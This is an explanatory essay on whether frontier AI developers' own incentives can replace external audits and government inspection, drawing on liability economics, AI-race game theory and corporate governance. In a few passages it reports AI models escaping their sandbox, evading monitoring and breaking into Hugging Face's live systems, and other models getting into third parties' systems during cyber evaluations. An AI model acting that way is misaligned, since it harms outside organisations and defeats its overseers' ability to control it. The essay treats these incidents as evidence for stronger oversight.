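# Internal Incentives versus External Audit and Inspection as Safeguards in AI Development

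## What are internal safeguards, external audits and inspections?

Internal safeguards, external audits and government inspections are the main ways to keep a company that builds powerful AI systems from creating or using something too dangerous. Internal safeguards are everything inside the company that encourages caution, from pay and culture to review bodies, internal auditors and self-imposed commitments. In an external audit, an independent body tests the company's claims or practices against a standard, using information the public does not have. In a government inspection, a public authority examines the company and can compel access and impose consequences.

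Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build models at or near the most capable level available. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best. These companies mostly decide for themselves what counts as too dangerous, whether a model has reached that point and how much to spend on preventing harm. They also do much of their own policing. Self-policing means looking for one's own violations and correcting them, with or without telling anyone.

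### From training run to release

Engineers first train a neural network on a very large amount of text, code and images, using thousands of chips. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the data well. The model then usually goes through reinforcement learning, where it attempts tasks, often with tools that let it write and run code, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Engineers save and test copies along the way. Staff then start using the model in their own work, and the company may release it to customers weeks or months later.

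*Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November 2026 account of its own practice, describes a main safeguard for each stage. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). During internal deployment, when the company itself uses a model, it tests alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and monitors behaviour closely. After release, it guards against misuse and misbehaviour at scale.

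Until recently, outsiders did much of their testing on a model's final version, shortly before release, when the public could first ask it for help with a cyberattack or a pathogen. Testing that late misses much of what can go wrong during development. In July 2026, during internal testing, OpenAI models exploited a flaw in their sandbox, evaded monitoring and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues recount in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic then disclosed three cases in which its own models, under cybersecurity evaluation, had got into other organisations' systems through misconfigured test environments. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that no test of a final version could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the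 trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it sells monitoring and wants the evaluator's job, but the order of events supports its argument.

Internal deployment carries its own dangers. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that a model in internal use often has access to the company's code, training infrastructure and security controls, and that some staff work with versions that lack the usual refusals. A misbehaving model, or a disloyal employee using a capable one, could sabotage safety research, corrupt the training of the next model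 or copy the weights outside the company.

Internal use also has a slower effect. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as "upstream" of release. When a company uses its best model for AI research, choices that no outsider can examine shape what the public gets later, and how soon. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), also places the new risks in development itself, before release.

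### Danger thresholds and safety frameworks

A danger threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which a developer must add safeguards, delay release or stop development. Developers publish their thresholds, and what they will do on reaching them, in documents called safety frameworks.

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published an example in 2024 in which the threshold is a model's ability to coach a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Once a model can do that, the developer may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the coaching from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it. In practice, that means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

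Developers usually test the model, compare the result with the threshold, and then carry on, add safeguards, delay or stop. Testing is difficult because nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would involve telling ordinary people to produce and release a weapon, giving half of them the model, and counting the successes in each group. Testers instead use substitutes, which range from laboratory work on harmless materials to written questions about chemistry and biology. The questions are much easier than the real task, so a poor score is some reassurance, but a good score is little evidence that the model would help with the real task. Even a poor score can mislead if the testers prompted the model badly or gave it too few tools. Some developers therefore leave a buffer and act when a model seems to be nearing the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it.

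Companies' safety frameworks differ in what they include. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine give conditions for halting deployment. Eight give conditions for halting development, and the other four state none.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. Models at "High" need safeguards before deployment, and models at "Critical" also need them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release them. In August 2026 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that a model called Astra might be at Critical for cybersecurity, meaning roughly that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without step-by-step human guidance. Weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, the company paused reinforcement learning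 for two weeks on the models it was preparing for deployment, held back its largest planned run and extended its monitoring, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Later that month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would move the checkpoint from the end of the process to the middle.

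Without outside involvement, a company sets the threshold, designs the test, interprets the score and decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. Each step requires judgement, and a company in a hurry can be lenient with itself at any of them.

### The ladder of checking

Other people can check those judgements, and who they are matters a great deal. The table shows the typical arrangement for five kinds of checker, ordered from closest to the project to most distant.

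| Checker | Who chooses it | Who pays | What it may see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team building the model | Its managers | The developer | Everything about its own work | Its own work, until a manager overrules it |
| A separate unit in the same company | Senior leadership or the board | The developer | Potentially anything in the company | Whatever leadership has agreed to; often it can only recommend |
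| A hired outsider | The developer | The developer or the outsider's own funders | What the contract allows, often just the model itself | Nothing |
| An independent auditor | The developer, within rules on independence, or a third party | Usually the developer | The non-public information it needs to test against a standard | Nothing directly; it can withhold approval, publish or alert others |
| A state inspector | The state | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | Whatever the law lets it demand | Whatever the law lets it forbid |

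The team that built a model knows it best and has the largest stake in its release. A separate unit within the company can review the model with somewhat more independence. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, the leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Internal audit is a more formal version, in which a unit examines the company's own controls and assures the board and others that they work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that listed companies, financial firms and public bodies routinely have such units. An internal auditor can also examine the use of unreleased models, which external checks had largely missed, but is still paid by the company.

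Outside evaluators hired by a developer are not its employees, but they have usually seen far less than its own staff. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025, most evaluators could only send a model questions and read its answers, as any customer can. Those with better access worked under confidential, one-off contracts, and developers had substantial influence over the work's timing, its scope and what was made public. Such an evaluator can embarrass a developer by publishing its findings, if its contract allows, but it cannot delay a model's development or release.

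A hired outsider becomes an independent auditor partly through access and partly through the terms of the job. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that the developer neither own nor govern the evaluator, that the two have no other significant business relationship, that no payment depend on the findings, and that the evaluator keep full editorial control. Brundage and colleagues also require a standard to measure against, and they distinguish four levels of assurance by how much the auditor must take on trust. By their definition, frontier AI auditing did not yet exist at the end of 2025.

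External assessment has since moved closer to an audit. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing part of its internal monitoring. In October, the company began giving a METR team "employee-like access", and METR is to publish the results, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The next month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. These arrangements fall between the third and fourth rows of the table. The access is approaching what an auditor needs, but the developers chose the assessors and gave the access voluntarily.

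State inspectors can examine a company without being invited. Charnock and colleagues list nuclear power, banking and meat production among the industries where on-site examination is routine. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank must give the inspectors a lockable room and read-only access to the relevant systems. The AI Security Institute is a state body that tests frontier models, but it has said that it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. Without powers to compel, it is closer to a well-connected outsider than to an inspector. A state can also license private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to certify or audit developers.

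People further from an AI project are generally more independent of the company but know less about the project. Insiders see nearly everything but answer to the company, while outsiders rely on the company to show them what it is doing. Giving outsiders employee-like access or legal powers is a way to try to get both independence and knowledge.

### Two tests, and two ways to fail them

Whether internal safeguards are enough depends on two tests. The first is whether developers put the promised safeguards in place before any model passes a danger threshold, whether in training, internal use or release. A developer could pass this test on paper by raising the threshold whenever a model came close, so moving a threshold deserves as much suspicion as crossing one. The second is whether heavy safety investment lasts, since safety work takes staff time and computing power every year that could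 go into the next product. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It is easier to commit that much in the month after a break-in than two years later with a competitor ahead.

A company can fail either test because it lacks the incentive to act or because it does not know that it should. Brundage and colleagues argue that self-assessment has both problems. They describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. They also argue that developers cannot fully foresee the risks of what they build, and that close-knit teams talk themselves out of their doubts.

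According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped in the Hugging Face incident, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. This looks like a failure of knowledge, but monitoring is expensive, so the misjudgement also saved OpenAI money. An outsider would struggle to tell whether the cost of monitoring had influenced the company's judgement, and the people who made the decision might struggle too.

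Bad incentives and ignorance need different remedies. Fines and lawsuits change a company's incentives, but if the company sincerely believes its model is harmless, they do little except make it look harder for problems. They may even discourage it from looking if it expects bad findings to hurt it. Outside assessors help with ignorance, but only up to a point. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know. This difficulty affects outside assessors as much as developers.

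### Three positions

Some people think self-governance is enough. They argue that developers understand their systems better than anyone else, and that the risk of losing customers, staff and reputation in a disaster will make them restrain themselves.

Others hold that outside checking is essential because no company can credibly assess its own work. Brundage and colleagues, who take this view, want private auditors to do most of the checking, with governments setting minimum standards and punishing negligent audits.

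The remaining position is enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes its own rules and the state checks and enforces them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act partly follow this model, since they require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Delaney and colleagues note that neither law sets a minimum standard for what the framework must contain.

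## Why would a developer hold back when nobody checks?

A frontier developer has reasons to be careful even when no outsider is checking. If its model caused a catastrophe, the company would suffer along with everyone else. Customers pay for models that work reliably, and people the company harms can sue. Many of its staff care about more than their salaries, and a scandal could lead to regulation that the company has so far avoided. If these pressures are strong enough, auditors and inspectors would mostly add cost and delay.

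In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, gave a fair account of developers' own incentives to be cautious before explaining why they doubted those incentives were enough. Drawing on the economics of product safety, they argued that buyers who can tell safe products from unsafe ones pay less for the unsafe ones, and that a company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years will protect its reputation. They also thought it wrong to treat companies as caring only about profit, because the people who run and staff them have other motives, which nearly always favour caution.

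Self-restraint may work better for AI than for some other dangerous technologies. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that many of the worst risks from advanced AI may fall first on its developers and their immediate users, whereas nuclear powers are less exposed to accidents with their own arsenals. That is plausible for a model that misbehaves inside its developer's network, but the victim of the Hugging Face break-in was another company.

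### How much of the harm the company bears

A company can lose no more than it has, but the harm to everyone else may be far larger.

Suppose that spending s billion dollars on safety leaves a catastrophe probability of 0.10 × e^(−s). With no spending the risk is 10%, and each further billion removes about 63% of whatever risk remains. If a catastrophe would cost the company L billion, its total expected cost is:

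C(s) = s + 0.10 × L × e^(−s)

The company should keep spending until one more dollar on safety saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. Setting the derivative to zero finds that point:

1 − 0.10 × L × e^(−s) = 0, so s = ln(0.10 × L)

The second derivative is positive, so this is a minimum. The remaining risk is 1/L.

A company that bears 50 billion of the loss spends ln 5, or about 1.6 billion, and leaves a 2% risk. If it bore the full social loss of 5,000 billion, it would spend ln 500, or about 6.2 billion, and leave a 0.02% risk. The extra 4.6 billion would reduce society's expected loss by 99 billion, from 100 billion to 1 billion, but the company doesn't spend it because it would get less than 1 billion of that saving.

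Nobody knows how safety spending affects catastrophic risk, and the curve here was invented for convenience. But the gap between private and social loss doesn't depend on the curve. A company can sincerely spend more than a billion dollars on safety and still leave a hundred times too much risk. In this example, a company with less than $10 billion to lose would spend nothing, because even its first dollar would save it less than a dollar.

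Underestimating the risk makes things worse. If the company that bears 50 billion wrongly believes that the starting risk is 1%, it also spends nothing, and the true risk stays at 10%. If it had to bear the full 5,000 billion, it would spend about 3.9 billion even with the same false belief, and the true risk would fall to 0.2%. That is still ten times the level it would choose if it knew the true starting risk.

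Conscience can also narrow the gap. If the company's leaders count a dollar lost by a stranger as a tenth as bad as a dollar lost by the company, they act as if a catastrophe would cost them $545 billion. They then spend about $4 billion on reducing the risk, which leaves it at roughly 0.2%. So leaders who care only moderately about strangers could reduce the risk substantially, provided they control the budget.

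Many people at these companies seem to care. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) mention an open letter from July 2026 in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. The letter is good evidence that staff are concerned. Their appeal to the government also suggests that they doubt their employers can slow down alone.

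### Can lawsuits close the gap?

If courts could make a developer pay for all the harm it caused, its private loss would equal the social loss. The company in the example would then spend 6.2 billion without any inspection. Liability is therefore the most direct way to strengthen internal incentives, and its main appeal is that the government doesn't have to decide which precautions are worth taking.

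Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared legal liability with direct safety rules. He argued that the better choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

A company's knowledge of its own activity is usually a reason to favour liability, because the company can choose the precautions that suit it. Developers know far more about their models than any government agency, but Askell and colleagues note that even people who understand a system's technical details may find its safety very hard to measure. OpenAI, for example, underestimated the model that escaped in July. Developers therefore have less of an advantage than, say, a factory owner who knows exactly which chemicals are in the tank.

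Liability is a much weaker incentive when a company is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay for the full harm it might cause. If the company in the example is worth 50 billion, it can lose only 50 billion even if a court orders it to pay 5,000 billion. It will plan for the smaller loss, and raising the damages further would change nothing. Askell and colleagues observe that companies may underweight catastrophic risks for this reason. A developer owned by a giant corporation has more to lose than a start-up, and mandatory insurance could add to the money available, but a large enough catastrophe would exhaust an insurer's funds too.

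A developer may also escape legal liability. If someone uses a model to help plan an attack, the victims may never learn which model it was, or be able to prove that it made the difference. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are spread so widely that no single company is clearly responsible. Future generations can't sue, and a catastrophe might leave no functioning courts.

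In most industries, liability is cheaper to run than regulation, because courts need to act only after something has gone wrong, whereas a regulator has to monitor everyone. This advantage matters less for frontier AI, because there are only a handful of developers and inspecting them would cost very little compared with the harm at stake.

For catastrophic risks, the limits on what a developer can pay and the chance that it will escape suit matter most, and both favour regulation. They matter less for ordinary harms. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the loss is modest and traceable, and the company can afford to compensate the customer. In the working-paper version of the article, Shavell (1983) similarly concluded that the state should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment.

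Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that neither liability nor safety regulation is always better and that using both is generally best. Regulators make mistakes because they lack information, while liability deters too little because some companies can't pay and others are never sued.

### When safety sells

A developer's customers can reward safety well before anyone goes to court. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one company provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that could use it to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can make such accidents rarer by paying for more safety training, and the agencies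 will pay a higher fee for a safer model.

Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profit. The provider has a weaker incentive because it has to bargain over its fees and so captures only part of the value its safety work creates. It may therefore invest too little. Frontier developers are in the provider's position. Tsoy also finds that a legal minimum standard raises safety investment, although a strict one could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

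Even this partial success covers only everyday errors, because Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The distinction matters because safety work raises a product's value when the buyer would suffer from the failure and can notice the improvement. A business wants a coding agent that follows instructions and doesn't delete its files, and it will soon switch if a rival's agent is more dependable.

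Safety work mostly costs the developer money without increasing sales when the failure it prevents would hurt strangers, be too rare for buyers to notice, or happen before there is anything to buy. Customers gain nothing when a developer protects its model's weights from theft, and they don't see the costly monitoring of unreleased models. Refusing to help with a dangerous experiment denies a few customers something they want. Alignment research has some commercial benefit, because a model that does what its users intend sells well. But a model that behaves well in ordinary use and badly in rare circumstances would sell just as well, at least until those circumstances arose.

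Buyers are also poor judges of safety. Askell and colleagues compare advanced AI to aviation software, which passengers can't check for safety themselves. People can wait and see which products fail, which is a reasonable way to learn about common, minor failures but a terrible way to learn about irreversible ones.

The fear of regulation has a similar weakness. New rules after a scandal would bind the whole industry, so the company that caused the scandal would bear only part of the burden, and a rich company might cope with the rules better than its smaller rivals. The fear also depends on people finding out about the trouble, which is far from certain when it happens during internal use. If a company behaves well because it expects inspectors to arrive otherwise, its good behaviour depends on a government that is able and willing to send them, rather than on internal incentives.

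### What a race does to caution

So far this section has considered a company on its own. Competition gives it another reason to cut corners, because it could use the time and computing power it spends on safety to try to finish ahead of its rivals.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman study this question with a simple game. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

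A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for them as a disaster. μ sets how much skill matters. When μ is low, teams are close in ability and a team can gain a lot by taking risks.

In one example, two teams (n = 2) have an enmity e of 1, μ is 1.5, and neither team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If both start at safety level s and one trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so it expects to gain ε × s × e/μ. But it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and the extra risk of ε in those cases lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en)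 = 1.5/2 = 0.75. At that level, neither team can do better by changing only its own choice (a Nash equilibrium), and the chance of disaster is 25%.

If each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's, the equilibrium safety level becomes x/(en − e + 1), or x/2 in this case. A team with a capability of 1.4 chooses a safety level of 0.7, while a team with 0.4 chooses 0.2, because the weaker team can win only by taking more risk. Averaging over the possible winners gives a risk of 1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), which is 50% here.

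If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on the gap between the top two teams, Δ. The leader wins, but it can choose a safety level of only Δ/e, the most caution it can take without giving its rival a reason to cut corners further. When e = 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3. The risk of disaster rises to 52%.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to this case and to two variations, all with μ = 1.5.

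| What the teams know | Safety level in equilibrium (at most 1) | Risk with two teams, enmity 1 | Risk with five teams, enmity 1 | Risk with two teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 25% | 70% | 0% |
| Only their own | x/(en − e + 1) | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 52% | 75% | 30% |

The risk usually rises with the number of teams, and it always falls as enmity falls. Adding teams can lower the risk slightly when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 4, for example, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

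Development is always safest when no developer knows anyone's capability, including its own. When enmity is high, it is most dangerous when every developer knows everyone's capability. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, such shared knowledge can be safer than each developer knowing only its own capability, as the last column shows.

Every team in this game suffers the disaster in full, whoever causes it. No team is judgment-proof or able to pass the harm on to outsiders. Even so, with two evenly matched teams, the chance of disaster can exceed one half. So even if a catastrophe would hit developers as hard as everyone else, that is not enough to ensure they will be careful.

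However, the game is highly simplified. Each unit of safety reduces speed by exactly one unit, the race happens once, and there are no customers, courts or chances to respond to a rival's behaviour. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found some of the same logic in real people's choices. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also took account of their opponents' earlier choices. They were playing a laboratory game, not running AI companies, but the temptation to gamble when behind is familiar.

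### When can rivals cooperate?

Askell and colleagues reply that a race to the bottom is possible but far from inevitable. Companies that would all prefer a safer race have a collective action problem, and people sometimes solve such problems.

They describe it with four payoffs. A company gets a if both it and its rival are careful, b if it is careful while the rival rushes, c if it rushes while the rival is careful, and d if both rush. If it believes that the rival will be careful with probability p, then being careful is the better choice when:

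p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

With invented payoffs of a = 4, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 2, the company should be careful if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will be careful too. If something reduced the loss from being careful while the rival rushed, raising b to 1, the company would need to be only more than half confident. But if c, the payoff for rushing past a careful rival, were 5, the company would do better to rush in a single round, however much it trusted its rival.

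The inequality implies that five things help cooperation: more trust, a bigger reward when everyone is careful, a smaller loss for a careful company whose rival rushes, a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a worse outcome when everyone rushes. Repetition also helps, because a company that cheats can expect retaliation later.

Askell and colleagues also question whether the race is as fierce as people assume. Arriving second has advantages, such as learning from the leader's research and mistakes, and AI development may be a contest to stay ahead that never ends. If being first is worth little, developers have little reason to sacrifice safety for it. This argument was more reassuring in 2019 than it is now, because companies now use their best models to speed up their own research, which could turn a small lead into a large one.

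Drug companies, like AI developers, profit from reaching the market early, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. According to Askell and colleagues, the most plausible explanation is that regulation, industry self-regulation, liability and market forces together have made drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. If that is right, their restraint depends partly on outside checking. For AI, Askell and colleagues recommend joint research, correcting false beliefs about rivals, and opening more of AI development to oversight, partly so that companies can show one another that they are keeping to shared norms.

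### Do later models leave room for self-restraint?

Economists have since studied races in which companies can watch and respond to each other. Of these models, Fudenberg and Koh's gives the most reason to expect self-restraint. Two firms continuously choose how fast to advance their capabilities, up to a top speed of 1, while safety knowledge improves at a constant speed, g, which is less than 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β.

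In the simplest case, the chance of disaster per unit of time is a constant, λ, whenever capability is ahead of safety. The outcome then depends on two cutoffs:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting mutual restraint is not.
- If λ is between that and (1 − g)α, both racing and restraint are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

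With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between them, both firms would be better off if both went slowly, but neither can bring that about alone. Each can hold back on the understanding that it will race if the other speeds up.

So self-interest can keep companies at a safe pace without government intervention, if the danger is great enough and they believe it is. A company that thinks the risk is small will race, and a company with a valuable lead has a strong incentive to think so. The result also assumes that companies care about a disaster only because of the profits they would lose. If they also cared about wider harm, restraint would be easier to sustain.

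Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can see a rival's models only after a delay, so a firm that races secretly can build a lead before anyone responds. Restraint fails at low risk however short the delay is, can survive any delay at high risk, and at intermediate risk fails once the delay passes a certain length. Such delays are normal in the industry, and there was one before GPT-4's launch. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models. Outside checking would then support self-restraint as well as substitute for it.

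This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who argued that information about rivals could make a race more dangerous. But the effect depends on how teams can respond. A team in a single sprint that learns its rival is close behind can only cut corners, while a team in a long contest can see that its rival is holding back and do the same. Frontier development has looked more like a long contest so far. If one company came close to a decisive lead, the last stretch could look much more like a sprint, and openness about capabilities might then do harm.

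Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The same logic could explain why executives who warn about AI keep building it, and why some of them ask for rules that would also bind their rivals.

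*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a conclusion almost opposite to Fudenberg and Koh's. In its winner-takes-all race between two equal players, a more damaging catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which they rush ahead despite the harm to society. Smaller disasters during the race don't stop them either, because the prize for winning remains. Fudenberg and Koh's firms, by contrast, keep earning money while they wait. How far danger deters a race therefore depends on whether second place is worth having, which is still an open question for the AI market. Sharing the prize and making companies liable would both help in the winner-takes-all case.

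Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to put numbers on the problem. Three companies race from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Going more slowly gives safety research time to catch up. A racing company will accept another month's delay only if that reduces the accumulated danger by at least:

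Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If one rule bound all three companies, they would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25%. Most of the difference between the two figures comes from competition for the prize.

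In Gan's main scenario, the racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while under the common rule they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. If only one company slowed to the common-rule pace, its rivals would slow down somewhat and the risk would fall to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. If the prize were smaller, rivals could respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up, which is one way a lone pause might backfire, as Anthropic has argued.

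These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 75% from a published scenario and chose κ to make the companies race as fast as that scenario assumed, so the exercise isn't evidence that real companies race that hard. If the starting risk is 25%, the common rule still cuts it to about 4%, but competition for the prize explains less of the gap.

Gan's results also suggest that audits can make AI companies more careful without giving them a reason to slow down. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes external audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's analysis, if such audits pushed every company to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. That reduction is worthwhile, but the companies would respond to the added safety by racing faster.

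### Sharing internal models

Internal model transparency is a proposal to directly reduce the incentive to race. Once a company started using a model internally, it would also have to give researchers at rival companies access to it.

A company that builds an excellent coding model can use it to improve everything else it makes, and its rivals have to chase the same advantage or fall behind. If rivals could use the model too, a lead in AI that does AI research would be worth much less. Some companies might then let others pay to develop such models and spend their own money elsewhere, without a regulator having to decide whether any particular model was safe.

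Gan gives some theoretical support for a more extreme version of giving rivals access to internal models, in which every company publishes its capability findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research, since any advance would move the whole industry forward. The companies would therefore choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. Access to internal models would give rivals much less, because they would get the finished tool without the methods behind it. But it would still shorten the delay that makes restraint so fragile in Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, and let rivals' safety teams look for problems the developer had missed.

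The proposal has serious drawbacks. In the short run it would probably speed up the companies that are behind, and having more companies at the front could make it harder to agree on a slowdown. Companies would still want better coding models because customers pay for them. If the rule covered only American companies, Chinese developers could carry on as before. Access also creates a security problem, because staff at several companies could use powerful models that may lack the usual refusals.

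A developer could also evade the rule by charging rivals absurd prices or giving them a weakened version of the model. Someone outside the company would have to check that rivals get the same model its own staff use.

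## Can safety staff inside a company stop a project?

The employees who know most about a model's dangers can test it, object to its release and sometimes delay it, but they rarely have the final say. At the leading developers, the power to stop a project for good belongs almost entirely to the chief executive and the board. Models of an AI race usually treat each company as a single decision-maker, although its employees have different jobs and concerns.

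### How rewards pull staff away from safety

Even staff who care about safety will do less safety work if their company rewards something else. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, a 1991 article about employees who divide their effort among several tasks. If an employer can measure only one of two tasks, rewarding that task draws effort away from the other.

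Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week, spending c hours on making a model more capable and s hours on making it safer. The engineer values both kinds of work equally, and each extra hour of either is worth a little less than the one before. The company can measure capability gains, so it pays a bonus worth b for each hour of capability work. The engineer then maximises:

U = 20 ln(c) + 20 ln(s) + b × c, where c + s = 40

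Moving an hour from safety to capability gains the engineer about 20/c + b and loses about 20/s. The engineer stops moving hours when the two are equal:

20/c + b = 20/s

With no bonus, the engineer spends 20 hours on each. Safety work falls to 11.7 hours when b is 1 and to 5.6 hours when b is 3, even though the engineer cares about safety as much as before and no manager has told anyone to neglect it.

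An equal bonus for safety hours would restore the even split, but good safety work is hard to recognise. An evaluator who finds no problems may have examined a safe model thoroughly or a dangerous one badly. If the company pays per completed evaluation, evaluators will do many quick ones.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer in this position should weaken the reward for the measurable task, sometimes to the point of paying a flat salary. That works perfectly in the example only because the engineer's hours are fixed, and real employees might work less without a bonus. They also proposed dividing the jobs, so that some people do the measurable work for a bonus and others do the hard-to-measure work for a salary.

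Separate safety teams roughly follow that second remedy. But staff at frontier developers often hold shares in their employer, which gain value when its products do well. Even a safety researcher on a flat salary may therefore gain a lot from a successful launch. The engineers have even less reason to think about safety once it is another team's job, so the safety team needs some way to make them listen.

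### Who can say no

Many companies organise their internal checks according to the three-lines model published by the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional association. The people who build and sell a product form the first line and manage its risks day to day. Risk specialists, the second line, advise and challenge them. Internal auditors, the third line, tell the board whether everyone else's controls work.

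A frontier developer's safety teams and advisory groups belong roughly in the second line. The third line would check the developer's governance as a whole and its compliance with its own safety framework, but *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* found little evidence, at the end of 2025, that anyone was doing either.

Anthropic gives one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, particular responsibility for its safety framework. Under the October 2024 version, the officer and the chief executive decided whether a model had reached a danger threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough for deployment. Because the company needed the officer's approval, the officer had more power than an adviser. Jared Kaplan, who took on the role that month, was also a co-founder and the chief science officer. Those positions gave Kaplan the authority and knowledge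 to object, but also a large stake in the research continuing.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is much further from daily decisions. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of its directors, and eventually a majority. The trustees cannot halt a training run themselves, but they can choose directors who would replace a chief executive for refusing to halt one. According to Anthropic's 2023 description of the trust, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent.

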